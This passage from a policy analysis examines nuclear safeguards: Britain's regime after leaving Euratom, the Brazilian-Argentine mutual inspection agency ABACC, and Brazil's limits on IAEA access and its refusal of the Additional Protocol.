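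When such differences go unexplained, a false entry is easier to overlook among the many innocent mismatches. ONR is helping the IAEA to understand them, which is one of the less visible tasks that Britain took over from Euratom.

### The revision of 2026

The 2023 review also found that some domestic deadlines did not fit Britain's international ones. Britain must report changes in a plant's design to the IAEA within 30 days, for example, but operators had all 30 days to tell ONR. An operator that used them all left ONR no time to check the information. The government first proposed to give operators 15 days and settled on 23 after they objected. The UK government's *Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit) Regulations 2019 and the Nuclear Safeguards (Fees) Regulations* (2026) sets out the final changes, which took effect in July 2026:

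| Duty of the operator | Before | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Report a design change | within 30 days | within 23 days |
| Give notice before packing an export | 7 days | 13 days |
| Give notice before unpacking an import | 4 days | 7 days |
| Keep accounting and operating records | 5 years | 30 years |

The longer retention period would help investigators if a loss were discovered decades later, as the history of Apollo suggests. It does not apply to records that operators had already destroyed.

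Operators must also replace Euratom's questionnaires about plant design with the IAEA's. Existing plants keep using the old form for a year, then report changes on the new one for two years. After three years, every plant that has not recently submitted the new form must do so. In the parliamentary debate (Hansard, *Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit and Fees) (Amendment) Regulations 2026*, 2026), Earl Russell warned that errors are most likely while records exist in two formats. The minister replied that ONR would work closely with operators. The change should make design information easier to share with the IAEA, but it probably will not remove the discrepancies in the accounts, which come from other reports.

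Like the European Commission, ONR can impose "particular safeguard provisions" on a plant, though it had not used this power by 2023. The revision made it an offence, from July 2026, for an operator to ignore these provisions. Asked why the change had taken so long, the minister said only that it required new regulations.

Operators no longer have to send a special report when they find more material than expected. The change matches the IAEA's requirements, and ONR still learns of such gains through its procedure for reporting incidents. The next official review is due in 2028.

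### Who checks the British government

As a nuclear-weapon state, Britain accepts safeguards voluntarily, and its agreement with the IAEA makes them "subject to exclusions for national security reasons only". In 2025 the IAEA chose four facilities at two sites from Britain's list and inspected them 31 times, down from 37 in 2024.

Britain's offer is generous by the standards of nuclear-weapon states. Sudakovova notes that Britain and the United States list all their civil facilities, while France lists only those with material that other countries require to be safeguarded. Russia lists only plants where inspectors can gain useful experience, and China mostly opens facilities when a supplier asks. Britain had four of the ten facilities that the IAEA selected across all five states in 2024, if the Japan Atomic Energy Agency counted facilities in the same way.

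The IAEA is particularly interested in stores of separated plutonium. When Sellafield starts to repackage its plutonium in 2028, cans will move from their present stores to a new one. Britain and the IAEA have agreed to put the new store under safeguards, so that the quantity of plutonium the IAEA covers stays the same.

The IAEA never did most of the inspecting in Britain. In 1996, Britain accounted for 30 per cent of Euratom's inspection days but 4 per cent of the IAEA's (Hansard, 1998). The IAEA's effort at Sellafield fell from about 290 person-days in 1994 to about 190 in 2000 (Hansard, 2001). Since Euratom inspections ended, most British plants no longer receive regular safeguards inspections from anyone outside the British state.

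For theft and careless bookkeeping, it may not matter much that ONR is a national regulator, because it knows the plants well from its safety and security work and can prosecute operators. The small number of inspections it carries out is a greater concern.

ONR is much less useful as a check on the government. The Commission could order Britain to correct Sellafield's accounts and threaten to take it to court, but a national regulator has no such power over the state that created it. If ministers wanted to secretly move civil plutonium into the weapons programme, only the IAEA's inspectors at four facilities would be well placed to notice.

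A government that already has nuclear weapons has little reason to do this secretly, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not forbid it from making more weapons. Britain also has a strong commercial reason to keep its promises. BEIS concluded that without safeguards the country could not import nuclear fuel, and its reactors, which supplied about a fifth of its electricity, would close once their fuel ran out. But trading partners can react only to a breach they know about, and they depend largely on accounts that ONR compiles.

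DESNZ concluded in 2023, on thin evidence, that the new system had broadly met its aim of matching Euratom's. In its questionnaire, 33 per cent of respondents called the regulations "very successful" in this respect and 55 per cent "moderately successful", percentages consistent with only nine respondents. The respondents were the main operators and ONR, which know the system best but have an interest in the answer. DESNZ also pointed out that the IAEA had continued to draw conclusions about Britain, but these cover only the facilities the IAEA selects.

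British oversight is probably weaker than it was under Euratom, mainly as a check on the state, although the practical danger seems small. The danger would be greater if a country without nuclear weapons left a regional authority. The IAEA would have to verify all of that country's nuclear material, which it has no duty to do in Britain, and could send more inspectors to make up for the lost regional inspections.

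## Mutual inspection in Brazil and Argentina

Under mutual inspection, two states check each other's nuclear plants. Argentine engineers verify uranium in Brazil, and Brazilian engineers verify it in Argentina. Euratom's inspection is supranational because its inspectors work for a common authority with powers over companies in every member state.

The Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) has run mutual inspections since the early 1990s. Its inspectors report to a joint secretariat in Rio de Janeiro, not to their own governments. If they find a breach, the agency takes it up with the government concerned rather than with the company. Both countries also kept their national authorities. For this reason, Marzo, Maceiras and colleagues, who work for the agency, object in *30 years of ABACC* to calling it a binational safeguards authority.

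### From a dam dispute to a common ledger

In the 1970s Brazil and Argentina quarrelled over hydroelectric dams on the Paraná River. Both had military governments that wanted to enrich uranium and extract plutonium, partly outside international safeguards. They settled the dam dispute in 1979 and signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980. Using declassified documents, Spektor (2015) argues in *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina* that outside pressure helped bring the two countries together, because they saw cooperation as a shared defence against it. The main exporters of nuclear technology had formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict sales, and the Carter administration was trying to keep sensitive technology from both countries.

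Each government began to tell the other about its enrichment work before telling the public. Argentina did so in 1983, after learning to enrich uranium at Pilcaniyeu in Patagonia, and Brazil did so in 1987 with its centrifuges. By then both countries had civilian presidents, Raúl Alfonsín in Argentina and José Sarney in Brazil, who had jointly declared in 1985 that their programmes were peaceful. Sarney toured Pilcaniyeu in July 1987, and Alfonsín toured Brazil's centrifuge plant at Aramar, in the state of São Paulo, in April 1988. The tours could not verify quantities of uranium, but they confirmed that civilians controlled the programmes, over the objections of some officers, and probably made it harder to keep technicians out later.

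Argentina first proposed mutual controls between 1983 and 1985, according to *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation*, the Wilson Center's transcript of a 2012 conference with former negotiators. Reaching an agreement therefore took at least six years. The editors warn that the negotiators remembered the process as smoother than the documents show. They suggest this is partly because a success story helps both countries fend off other controls.

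In 1990 Presidents Carlos Menem of Argentina and Fernando Collor of Brazil issued a declaration at Foz do Iguaçu. NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks, describes the declaration as the basis for bilateral control. The two countries also drew up a common accounting system that year. The Bilateral Agreement of July 1991 gave this system legal force and created ABACC. Both congresses had ratified the agreement by December.

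The first version of the common system followed the IAEA's older rules for specified items because the two countries' existing safeguards agreements followed those rules. After the governments decided to accept comprehensive safeguards, officials rewrote the system to fit the model agreement, INFCIRC/153.

### Why the Non-Proliferation Treaty came last

Brazil and Argentina considered the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) discriminatory because it made an exception for the five nuclear-weapon states. The Bilateral Agreement, by contrast, gives both parties the same duties. Spektor reports that the two foreign ministries also expected closer nuclear relations to reduce the pressure to join the NPT. The two countries could show that their programmes were peaceful while staying outside the treaty.

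The bilateral route also gave Brazil and Argentina more influence over the terms of the IAEA's involvement. In December 1991 the two countries, ABACC and the IAEA signed the Quadripartite Agreement (INFCIRC/435), which entered into force in March 1994. Its text, *1991 Agreement between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (Centre for International Law, 1991), records that the two states "voluntarily requested" IAEA safeguards that take their common system into account. The IAEA therefore verifies the findings of a system that Brazil and Argentina designed themselves.

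The text of the agreement gives little sign that Brazil and Argentina chose this route to get weaker inspections. It covers all nuclear material in all nuclear activities, whereas the model agreement covers only peaceful activities. The IAEA makes independent measurements, as in the model, and the two inspectorates must avoid unnecessary duplication, as in the Euratom agreement. In a protocol, the IAEA promises to treat ABACC no less favourably than comparable state and regional systems, much like the promise that Japan obtained.

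By the time Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, they had already accepted most of its requirements. In 1994 they had also brought into force the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America. The IAEA accepted the Quadripartite Agreement as fulfilling the safeguards obligations of both treaties.

### Twelve officials and a hundred part-time inspectors

A four-member Commission, with two members from each country, governs ABACC. It oversees a secretariat of six Argentines and six Brazilians, with eleven support staff. One Argentine and one Brazilian serve as secretary and deputy secretary, and they swap roles every year. *ABACC to the future* (Dunlap, 2022) describes how an Argentine and a Brazilian official share each main task, such as accounting or planning inspections. An official who wanted to overlook a discrepancy at home would therefore need a colleague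 from the other country to agree.

The secretariat can call on about a hundred inspectors, whom the governments nominate and the Commission appoints. They work in their own country's nuclear industry and join ABACC only for missions. Dunlap puts the budget at about $5 million a year, which the two countries share equally. The real cost may be higher if the inspectors' regular employers keep paying them during missions.

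ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) gives these figures for the year:

| 2024 | In Argentina | In Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities | 50 | 25 |
| Enrichment plants among them | 2 | 3 |
| Verifications of physical inventories | 30 | 18 |
| Interim and short-notice inspections | 20 | 27 |
| Unannounced inspections | 2 | 15 |
| Visits to verify plant design | 39 | 22 |
| Inspector-days | 156 | 387 |

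Brazil has half as many facilities as Argentina but took up 71 per cent of the inspector-days. It averaged more than 15 days per facility, compared with about three in Argentina. The year was unusual because the Angra 2 power plant moved spent fuel into dry storage from April to September, which required inspectors to be there almost continuously. Mainly as a result, the total number of inspector-days rose by 60 per cent from 2023.

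ABACC reports 119 inspections at 75 facilities in 2025, up from 112 inspections the year before. The two countries held 4,780 significant quantities of nuclear material, an increase of almost 3 per cent. Marco Marzo, ABACC's secretary in 2024, counts more than 3,500 inspections since the agency began, over 350 of them unannounced (Marzo 2025, in *Future Challenges of Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Safeguards*).

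In ABACC's first thirty years, the stock of uranium tripled and that of plutonium grew fivefold, while the number of officials stayed the same. This is less worrying if most of the new plutonium is in spent fuel, which inspectors can count as items and keep under seals and cameras. But inspectors can need many days when such fuel is moved, as the Angra 2 campaign shows.

### A joint inspection from notice to conclusion

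By the time a Brazilian enrichment plant is due for its annual stocktaking, ABACC has collected the plant's accounting reports through the Brazilian authorities, checked them and sent the accounts to the IAEA. ABACC and the IAEA have also planned the year's inspections together. Before a routine visit, the IAEA must give ABACC and Brazil at least 24 hours' notice if the plant handles uranium enriched above 5 per cent or plutonium, and a week's notice for most other plants.

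ABACC calls Argentine inspectors to its headquarters in Rio de Janeiro. Marzo and colleagues explain that staff there brief the inspectors on the plant's current operations and any unresolved discrepancies. The inspectors discuss which items to measure, and they receive the accounts, seals, sampling bottles and instruments they will need.

At the plant, ABACC inspectors coordinate their work with the IAEA team. The two teams audit the records with software that ABACC developed for joint use. They count and weigh containers, measure some of them with portable instruments, and check seals and camera recordings. When both agencies need samples, they take them together from the same randomly chosen items. ABACC has no laboratory of its own, so it uses existing ones in the two countries. A sample from Brazil may go to Argentina for analysis.

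ABACC and the IAEA share most of their monitoring equipment. At the end of 2024, ABACC owned 47 of the 80 surveillance cameras in the two countries. The IAEA has to authenticate the equipment it shares, as it does at Rokkasho.

Back in Rio, the inspectors write a report that includes their judgement of any discrepancies. The permanent staff then evaluate it again and notify the national authority of the result. ABACC also sends its inspection reports to the IAEA, which draws its own conclusion about each material balance area and informs ABACC. If a discrepancy remains unresolved, the secretariat may report it to the Commission as an anomaly. The Commission informs the government concerned, which must correct any breach of the Bilateral Agreement.

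Annual stocktakings are not enough at an enrichment plant because the operator could enrich uranium further than declared between visits. ABACC and the IAEA therefore agreed on unannounced inspections and swipe sampling, in which inspectors wipe surfaces and send the cloths to a laboratory. Particles on the cloths can reveal how highly the plant has enriched uranium, even after any misuse has ended.

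Surprise visits work better the more often they happen. If all 15 unannounced inspections in Brazil in 2024 took place at its three enrichment plants, each plant received about five. If the dates are random, the chance that at least one visit to a plant coincides with misuse is about 35 per cent for misuse lasting a month and about 76 per cent for misuse lasting three months. Swipe samples raise the odds of detection, but the rules make the visits less of a surprise. The IAEA must, where practicable, tell ABACC and the state the general periods in which it expects to inspect, and the two agencies coordinate their unannounced visits as far as feasible.

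The agencies also train their inspectors together. ABACC (2025) reports that six of its inspectors and six from the IAEA took a course that December on inspecting Brazil's enrichment plants. Brazil's navy and the company that runs the plant at Resende helped organise it.

### Whether neighbours would report each other

Critics of mutual inspection can point to a case in which Argentina kept quiet about a possible Brazilian step towards a bomb to protect relations between the two countries. In the 1980s the Brazilian military had a nuclear test site at Cachimbo, in the Amazon. It came to light in 1986, but the government denied it until 1990. Spektor finds that Argentina had known of the site and decided not to let it disrupt the improvement in relations. The two foreign ministries had also coordinated how their presidents would tell the public about the secret programmes.

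Argentina had no inspection agreement with Brazil at the time, so it had no duty to report what it knew. According to Spektor, the Brazilian army, navy and air force ran small, separate research efforts because they were competing for money, and the project seems to have aimed only at low enrichment. Argentina knew something about this secret work and may have kept quiet because it saw little danger. An inspectorate, however, is supposed to report what it finds and let others judge the danger.

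The usual answer to the charge of collusion is that the two countries are rivals. Argentina would have more to fear from a Brazilian bomb than almost anyone else, so Argentine inspectors should look harder than officials from a distant country. Some scholars interpret the programmes of the 1970s as insurance against each other. The University of Birmingham's *Workshop on The Origins of Argentina Brazil Nuclear Cooperation* (2012) rejects this interpretation and concludes that the countries were political rivals but their rivalry never became nuclear. Spektor likewise finds no sign that either side feared the other's nuclear programme enough to start an arms race.

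If they are right, the rivalry argument is weaker than it appears, because inspectors who do not expect to find a weapons programme may search less carefully. A second incentive does not depend on fear. Both countries use ABACC to show the world that their programmes are peaceful, and a secret diversion in one would discredit the other, which had vouched for it. Each therefore has a reason to prevent cheating, but also a reason to settle an embarrassing discovery quietly.

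The IAEA's own checks are therefore a better protection against collusion between Brazil and Argentina. If the two countries agreed to hide missing uranium at a declared plant, they would also have to deceive the IAEA, whose inspectors take their own sample from the same container and can ask for more measurements. Marzo notes that ABACC has carried out most of its inspections together with the IAEA.

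ABACC's findings therefore have the same limit for other countries as a national inspectorate's. Mutual inspection also benefits Argentina and Brazil in a way that IAEA inspection alone would not, because engineers from each country regularly see inside the other's plants.

### Inspectors with other jobs

ABACC's use of inspectors from the nuclear industry raises a different problem, because an industry that supplies the inspectors is not fully independent of them. The Quadripartite Agreement, like the model agreement, makes the operators' independence from the inspectorate a factor in how much the IAEA inspects.

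Sending inspectors across the border removes the most obvious conflict of interest, because they do not inspect their own employer's plant and do not embarrass a superior if they find an error. But inspectors know that colleagues of the people they are inspecting may soon visit their own workplace, and both sides could benefit from being lenient. Euratom's permanent officials do not have this particular problem.

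The Commission's independence is also unclear. According to Dunlap, each country's two members in 2022 came from its foreign ministry and its nuclear authority, although Marzo describes ABACC as independent of both governments. The governments therefore choose the people who would receive a report of an anomaly, even though either government might want to hide it. Because each country has two members, neither has the majority to dismiss a finding against itself or to insist on one against the other.

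The inspectors' limited time may matter as much as their loyalties. In 2024 ABACC used 28 Argentine inspectors in Brazil, for an average of about 14 inspector-days each, and 27 Brazilian inspectors in Argentina, for an average of about six. People who inspect so rarely could lose practice, although ABACC trained 51 participants in courses and workshops that year. ABACC's planning officer, Sonia Fernández Moreno, told Dunlap that its inspectors know the technology they examine, while IAEA inspectors may not know every plant in such detail. An enrichment specialist is more likely to notice an odd pipe, but may also be more inclined to accept a fellow specialist's explanation for it.

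*Three Decades of ABACC* (Gonzalez, de Araujo et al., 2024) mentions a safeguard against these weaknesses, which is that the guidelines for cooperation with the IAEA can be revised as ABACC's technical effectiveness and functional independence change. The IAEA can therefore ask for a different division of work if it loses confidence in ABACC.

### A better way to sample uranium gas

ABACC's technical work is a good answer to doubts about its competence. One example is the ABACC-Cristallini method for sampling uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process. Uranium hexafluoride is a gas when heated and reacts with moist air to form a toxic, corrosive acid. Inspectors traditionally collect it as a gas and then have to transport it safely to a laboratory. In the ABACC-Cristallini method, they pass the gas over alumina pellets, which hold the uranium in solid form. This makes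 the sample safer to handle and, according to NTI, the procedure quicker and less intrusive.

Laboratories in Argentina, Brazil, Germany, Belgium and France tested the method with the IAEA, and the standards organisation ASTM International later certified it. ABACC first used it in a routine inspection in 2024, more than fifteen years after first publishing it internationally. At that time, ABACC was still working with the IAEA on approval for the IAEA's routine use. Until the IAEA approves the method, inspectors may have to use two sampling procedures when both agencies need samples of the gas.

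The method shows that a small agency can develop technology that larger ones want to use, but not that it would report a violation by a member state. ABACC said it had no evidence of non-compliance in either country for 2024, though one would expect the same finding from an inspectorate that was too friendly to look closely.

### What the agencies still do twice

ABACC and the IAEA have agreed on about forty sets of procedures for sharing equipment, and in 2024 they held 28 technical meetings, some of them with the national authorities. Some duplication remains because each has to reach an independent conclusion. Both send inspectors to the same stocktaking, take samples from the same containers, and evaluate the results. The IAEA's "one job, one person" arrangement with Euratom avoided more of this duplication.

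Marzo argues that the IAEA could rely much more on regional inspectorates. In 1999 experts convened by the IAEA's director general proposed ways for the agency to include regional findings in its planning and evaluations. Marzo says that the secretariat never took up these proposals, or later studies on how it could audit regional inspections statistically. The IAEA also considers how effective a regional system is when planning its own work, but according to Marzo it has never published the standard that such a system must meet. If so, ABACC cannot know which improvements would persuade the IAEA to inspect less.

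The complaint about the missing standard is fair, but Marzo's evidence on cost is less convincing. He calculates that the countries covered by Euratom and ABACC account for about 37 per cent of the IAEA's spending on safeguards. Many of these countries have large nuclear industries, so the IAEA would spend a lot on them even if it duplicated none of the regional agencies' work. Most of the possible savings would be in Europe. ABACC used 874 inspector-days in 2023, including travel and preparation, while the IAEA spent more than 14,000 days on verification in the field worldwide. Even if every ABACC day could replace an IAEA day, the IAEA would save only about 6 per cent of its days in the field.

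## Brazil's limits on inspectors' access

ABACC and the IAEA inspect the nuclear plants and material that Brazil declares, but Brazil has limited what they can see. In 2004 it hid the centrifuges at its new enrichment plant in Resende behind panels. It has also refused an Additional Protocol, which would let the IAEA look for undeclared activities. Inspectors can mostly make up for the hidden centrifuges by following the uranium through the plant. It is much harder to make up for the lack of a protocol, because ABACC checks largely the same declared material as the IAEA.

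### The panels at Resende

A centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas at high speed to separate the lighter uranium-235 from uranium-238. One machine separates very little, so pipes connect many machines into a cascade. In 2000 the state company Indústrias Nucleares do Brasil ordered a plant from the Brazilian navy, which had designed the centrifuges. The first module was to contain four cascades.

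IAEA inspectors visited the Resende plant in April 2004, before it started operating. According to the Arms Control Association, an American group that follows weapons treaties, Brazil kept many centrifuge components out of their sight and let them monitor only the surroundings and the uranium entering and leaving.

Brazil's reason for limiting access was commercial secrecy. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil Denies IAEA Full Access to Enrichment Sites* reports that Brazil claimed an efficiency gain of up to 30 per cent. Squassoni and Fite's *Brazil as Litmus Test* explains that the Brazilian design uses two magnetic bearings instead of one. Brazil reportedly feared that two hours would not be enough to cover them before inspectors entered the hall. According to Agência Brasil, the science ministry denied hindering inspectors, and the minister, Eduardo Campos, called doubts about Brazil's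 peaceful intentions unacceptable.

The Wisconsin Project's *Brazil’s Nuclear Puzzle* argues that Brazil was probably hiding where its centrifuges came from. In 1996 Brazil arrested Karl-Heinz Schaab, who had worked for a German company that developed centrifuges for the European enrichment consortium Urenco. Germany wanted to try him for selling blueprints to Iraq, and the paper cites evidence that he had also helped Brazil. If he had, an inspector who saw the centrifuges might have recognised the design. Both explanations could be true, since Brazil may have improved a borrowed design and wanted to protect its improvements. The design's origin matters for stopping illicit trade, but the IAEA did not need to know it to find out whether uranium was being diverted.

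On 19 October Brazil let inspectors see the pipes and valves, while other components stayed behind panels. The inspectors returned in mid-November to confirm details of the plant. On 24 November Campos announced that the plant would start up before the end of the year, though an IAEA spokeswoman told the Los Angeles Times that the agency was still assessing the inspection approach (*Brazil, IAEA Reportedly Reach Pact*). The next day IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei announced an agreement in principle. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005) quotes him as confident that the IAEA could do "credible inspections" while Brazil protected its commercial secrets.

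Squassoni and Fite report that the compromise allowed Brazil to cover the bearings in the first module but required new casings for later modules. The compromise also included extra seals and surveillance where uranium gas enters and leaves the cascades.

Both articles describe a negotiation between Brazil and the IAEA, and neither describes ABACC as helping to settle it, although ABACC also had to inspect the plant. ABACC could not have settled the matter for the IAEA, which needs its own evidence. ABACC contributed through the inspections that followed. Peixoto (2010), in *Non-Proliferation and Safeguards*, lists joint and independent unannounced inspections among ABACC's measures. He also argues that a regional agency can depart from universal procedures because it oversees only a few plants, which is useful at a plant with an unusual layout.

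### Managed access or refusal

Managed access lets a state cover whatever it has a legitimate reason to protect, while inspectors still get the evidence they need. They might see a pipe but not the machine behind it, or measure a sample without learning how the plant produced it. The model Additional Protocol allows such arrangements for commercial secrets, but they must not prevent the IAEA from giving credible assurance that there are no undeclared materials or activities. If the covering keeps inspectors from getting the evidence they need and the state offers no other way to get it, the state has refused access.

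By this standard, Brazil refused access in April and granted managed access in October. In April it offered tests on uranium entering and leaving the plant, which would be useful once the plant was running. But the cascades did not yet contain uranium gas, and the inspectors needed to know how the plant was built, much of which they could learn from the pipes and valves.

A Brazilian diplomat told the American embassy that the talks were routine and that the IAEA already had safeguards arrangements for 35 other Brazilian facilities, according to a November 2004 cable in Scoop's *Brazil and the IAEA*. The diplomat described the technical discussions fairly but played down the initial refusal. Critics worried that a concession to Brazil would set a precedent for Iran, whose secret enrichment programme had recently come to light. But a concession need not have helped Iran if the IAEA insisted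 that both countries show inspectors enough to rule out misuse. Brazil also had a strong reason to settle, because it wanted the IAEA's acceptance before it started the plant.

### Following the uranium

Inspectors can treat the cascades as a closed box and measure what goes in and what comes out. Suppose a plant takes in 100 tonnes of natural uranium in a year. It produces reactor fuel enriched to 4 per cent and leaves depleted uranium, or tails, at 0.3 per cent:

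| Flow | Uranium (kg) | Enrichment (%) | Uranium-235 (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed | 100,000 | 0.711 | 711 |
| Product | 11,108 | 4 | 444 |
| Tails | 88,892 | 0.3 | 267 |

Both the total uranium and the uranium-235 must balance. If the operator secretly enriched some of the feed to weapons grade (90 per cent) and removed one significant quantity, 25 kg of uranium-235, the total would fall by only about 28 kg, or 0.03 per cent of the feed, which inspectors could easily miss by weighing. But 25 kg is 3.5 per cent of the uranium-235. If inspectors can measure the uranium-235 balance with a standard error of 0.2 per cent, or 1.4 kg, they will notice the loss. At a plant ten times as large, the standard error would be about 14 kg, and the same loss could be mistaken for measurement error.

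The balance does not detect the use of undeclared uranium. If an operator feeds in 6 tonnes of undeclared natural uranium and removes the product, the declared figures still balance. By the standard formula for enrichment work, the example plant would need about 33 days to make 25 kg of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 90 per cent this way. Starting with 750 kg of undeclared uranium already enriched to 4 per cent, it would need about nine days. Real misuse would take longer, because the operator would have to rearrange the cascades and let the gas settle.

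Inspectors need to see the piping because valves and pipes can reveal where undeclared feed enters and its product leaves. The piping can also reveal connections between cascades that normally run in parallel, which an operator may have to make to reach high enrichment. Nuclear Engineering International reports that inspectors at Brazil's centrifuge plants take gas samples from process lines as well as cylinders, to check that the enrichment matches the plant's design and operation.

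Unannounced visits also help, but they are less effective when misuse is brief. With five random visits a year, the chance that at least one falls within a nine-day period is about 12 per cent. Swipe samples partly make up for this because they can reveal misuse after it has ended.

The panels still conceal how efficient the machines are. Flow measurements show a plant's output but not its capacity. If the centrifuges work better than Brazil has declared, the operator could in principle meet the declared output and use the spare capacity for something else. A panel could also hide a small connection. These risks seem tolerable at a plant under cameras, seals and frequent inspection. But even with complete access to Resende, the IAEA could not tell whether centrifuges of the same type were running elsewhere in Brazil.

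### What the protocol would add

The Quadripartite Agreement and the model Additional Protocol give the IAEA these rights:

| Subject | Quadripartite Agreement | Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared sites | Special inspection if the state's information is inadequate, normally with the state's agreement | Access to places the IAEA names for environmental sampling, normally at 24 hours' notice |
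| Other buildings at a declared nuclear site | Routine inspectors keep to agreed strategic points | Any place on the site, at two hours' notice during an inspection |
| Environmental samples | Where inspectors already have access | Also at other places; over a wide area if the Board approves the method |
| Research without nuclear material | No general duty to report | Reports on fuel-cycle research that the state funds, authorises or carries out |
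| Manufacture of centrifuges | No general duty to report | Reports on where it takes place and on what scale |

The agreement therefore allows the IAEA to ask about an undeclared site, but requesting a special inspection comes close to making an accusation. Under the protocol, the IAEA can make an ordinary request to visit a site to resolve a question. The state can still manage the access, and if it cannot let inspectors in, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA by other means.

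For Brazil, the last two rows of the table may matter most. Its navy develops centrifuges, and a centrifuge without uranium in it does not appear in any material balance. Reports on manufacture would let analysts compare the number of machines Brazil makes with the number its declared plants could need. The IAEA can sometimes obtain related information elsewhere. When the press reported in 2024 that France would keep helping Brazil with its submarines, the IAEA asked France for details under France's own protocol. But the IAEA cannot learn this way about work that Brazil does without foreign help, and the navy presents its nuclear technology as indigenous.

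### Brazil's reasons and the replies

Brazil's first reason is disarmament. In its statement to the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), Brazil (2026) argues that non-proliferation cannot advance "in isolation from" the duty of nuclear-weapon states to disarm. Brazil has permanently renounced nuclear weapons in its constitution and in treaties, while those states increasingly rely on them. An earlier Brazilian report, published by the United Nations (2015), rejected using proliferation concerns as a "pretext" for new duties on countries that had already given up the nuclear option.

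The complaint about unequal duties is justified, but an Additional Protocol would also benefit Brazil's neighbours, which have no nuclear weapons either. Kassenova (2016), in *Brazil, Argentina, and the Politics of Global Nonproliferation and Nuclear Safeguards*, doubts that the lack of progress on disarmament is the main obstacle. She finds that Brazil and Argentina worry more that rich countries will use non-proliferation to restrict their access to technology, as the United States tried to do in the 1970s and 1980s. If she is right, progress on disarmament alone would probably not persuade Brazil to sign an Additional Protocol.

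Brazil's second concern is secrecy. It has invested heavily in its centrifuges and naval reactor and does not want inspectors to take the designs abroad. Supporters of the protocol reply that managed access addresses this problem, and the Resende compromise supports their argument. Squassoni and Fite report Brazilian comments that a Brazilian protocol would need a national security exclusion like the American one. Such an exclusion could cover the places in Brazil that the IAEA would most need to inspect, whereas in a nuclear-weapon state it covers weapons work already known to exist.

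Brazil's third argument is that it already accepts more inspection than most countries. In a working paper for an earlier NPT review conference, Brazil (2022) describes its two layers of inspection, by ABACC and the IAEA, as among the most robust in existence. It adds that its navy's nuclear facilities are the only military ones under IAEA safeguards.

Frequent inspection of known plants does not replace a search for unknown ones. Brazil cites the IAEA's annual finding of no sign that *declared* material was diverted, which is the narrower of the agency's two findings. In June 2026 the European Union told the IAEA's Board that Additional Protocols were indispensable for credible assurance about undeclared material and activities. ABACC could fill this gap only if Brazil and Argentina gave it rights similar to those in an Additional Protocol to visit undeclared places, take samples and receive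 information about research. The IAEA would still have to verify ABACC's findings, so it would need some of the same rights.

A Brazilian diplomat argued in 2004 that an open democracy with a good record did not need the protocol. Squassoni and Fite criticized Brazil's secrecy but saw no reason to question its basic commitment to remain without nuclear weapons. Japan and the EU's members are also democracies, however, and they accept the protocol. Verification would lose much of its value to other countries if governments that seemed trustworthy could be exempt.

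Brazil's strongest argument is that the NPT requires a comprehensive safeguards agreement, while the Additional Protocol is voluntary. According to Squassoni and Fite, Brazil joined the NPT on the assumption that it would not have to accept further safeguards. Brazil therefore has good grounds to object if others treat the protocol as an obligation, but this argument does not widen the assurance the IAEA can provide.

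### "Pending this"

In 2011 the exporting countries in the Nuclear Suppliers Group had to decide whether Brazil's position should affect trade. The group's new guidelines made an Additional Protocol a condition for buying technology to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. Brazil and Argentina, both members, insisted on recognition for ABACC. The group therefore also accepted countries that did not yet have a protocol but applied suitable safeguards with the IAEA, including "a regional accounting and control arrangement".

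Brazil's foreign ministry read the clause as recognising ABACC's safeguards as "an alternative criterion to the Additional Protocol". Piet de Klerk, then the group's chairman, said the protocol was the norm for such exports. Specialists whom Kassenova quotes read "pending this" as expressing hope that the two countries would eventually sign protocols or adopt their key elements.

The wording favours de Klerk's interpretation, because "pending" makes sense only if the drafters expected something to follow. In practice, Brazil got most of what it wanted, because the clause has no deadline and a country that meets its terms is as eligible as one with a protocol. The group thus accepted ABACC as sufficient for trade without finding that it gives the same assurance as a protocol. *The NSG decision on sensitive nuclear transfers* (Jonas, Carlson and Goorevich, 2012) describes ABACC's safeguards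 as strict, but strict checks on declared material are compatible with either interpretation.

Suppliers may accept other substitutes for the Additional Protocol. In November 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, called the inspection terms of a planned US-Saudi nuclear agreement "very satisfactory", although they do not include the protocol. Petronotícias' *Agência Atômica aprova acordo nuclear entre Estados Unidos e Arábia Saudita* reports that inspectors could visit nuclear installations at two hours' notice, but no other sites. Such terms help Brazil's political case, but they leave the same gap as ABACC.

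Argentina also remains outside the protocol. In June 2026 the European Union congratulated the countries whose protocols had entered into force since the start of 2025, and it named only Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Guinea and Somalia. Argentina's objections have been less tied to a military project than Brazil's. It defended ABACC's status in the suppliers' group and questioned the IAEA's plans to evaluate each state as a whole, though by 2016 an Argentine representative saw an improvement in how the agency consulted governments. By Brazil's account, each state decides whether to sign, so Argentina could do so alone. The IAEA would then have wider rights in one of ABACC's two countries than in the other, and Brazil would find it harder to present ABACC as equivalent to the protocol.

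### Fuel for a submarine

Brazil is developing a nuclear-powered submarine with conventional weapons. The NPT does not prohibit this, but inspectors cannot reach a submarine at sea. Article 13 of the Quadripartite Agreement therefore provides for "special procedures" while nuclear material is in use for propulsion, including in a prototype on land. Brazil must agree on an arrangement with the IAEA and promise not to use the material for nuclear explosives. The IAEA must know the total quantity and composition of the material, but the arrangement may not require classified knowledge of the submarine. Normal safeguards resume when the material returns to other uses.

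Inspectors could, for example, identify and measure the fuel before it goes into the reactor and check it again when it comes out. These checks may be years apart, and between them the IAEA would need other evidence that the fuel was still there. Brazil plans to store spent submarine fuel in a pool and then in dry storage, "whereupon" it would return to ordinary safeguards. If this means that the special procedures also cover the pool, inspectors could have limited access to fuel that is no longer at sea. The arrangement should specify whether the procedures cover the pool.

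Brazil argues that the submarine poses no proliferation risk because it will use low-enriched uranium and Brazil has no plans to reprocess the fuel. Using low-enriched uranium reduces the risk but does not eliminate it. The uranium would need further enrichment before it could be used in a weapon, and Brazil has the technology to do this.

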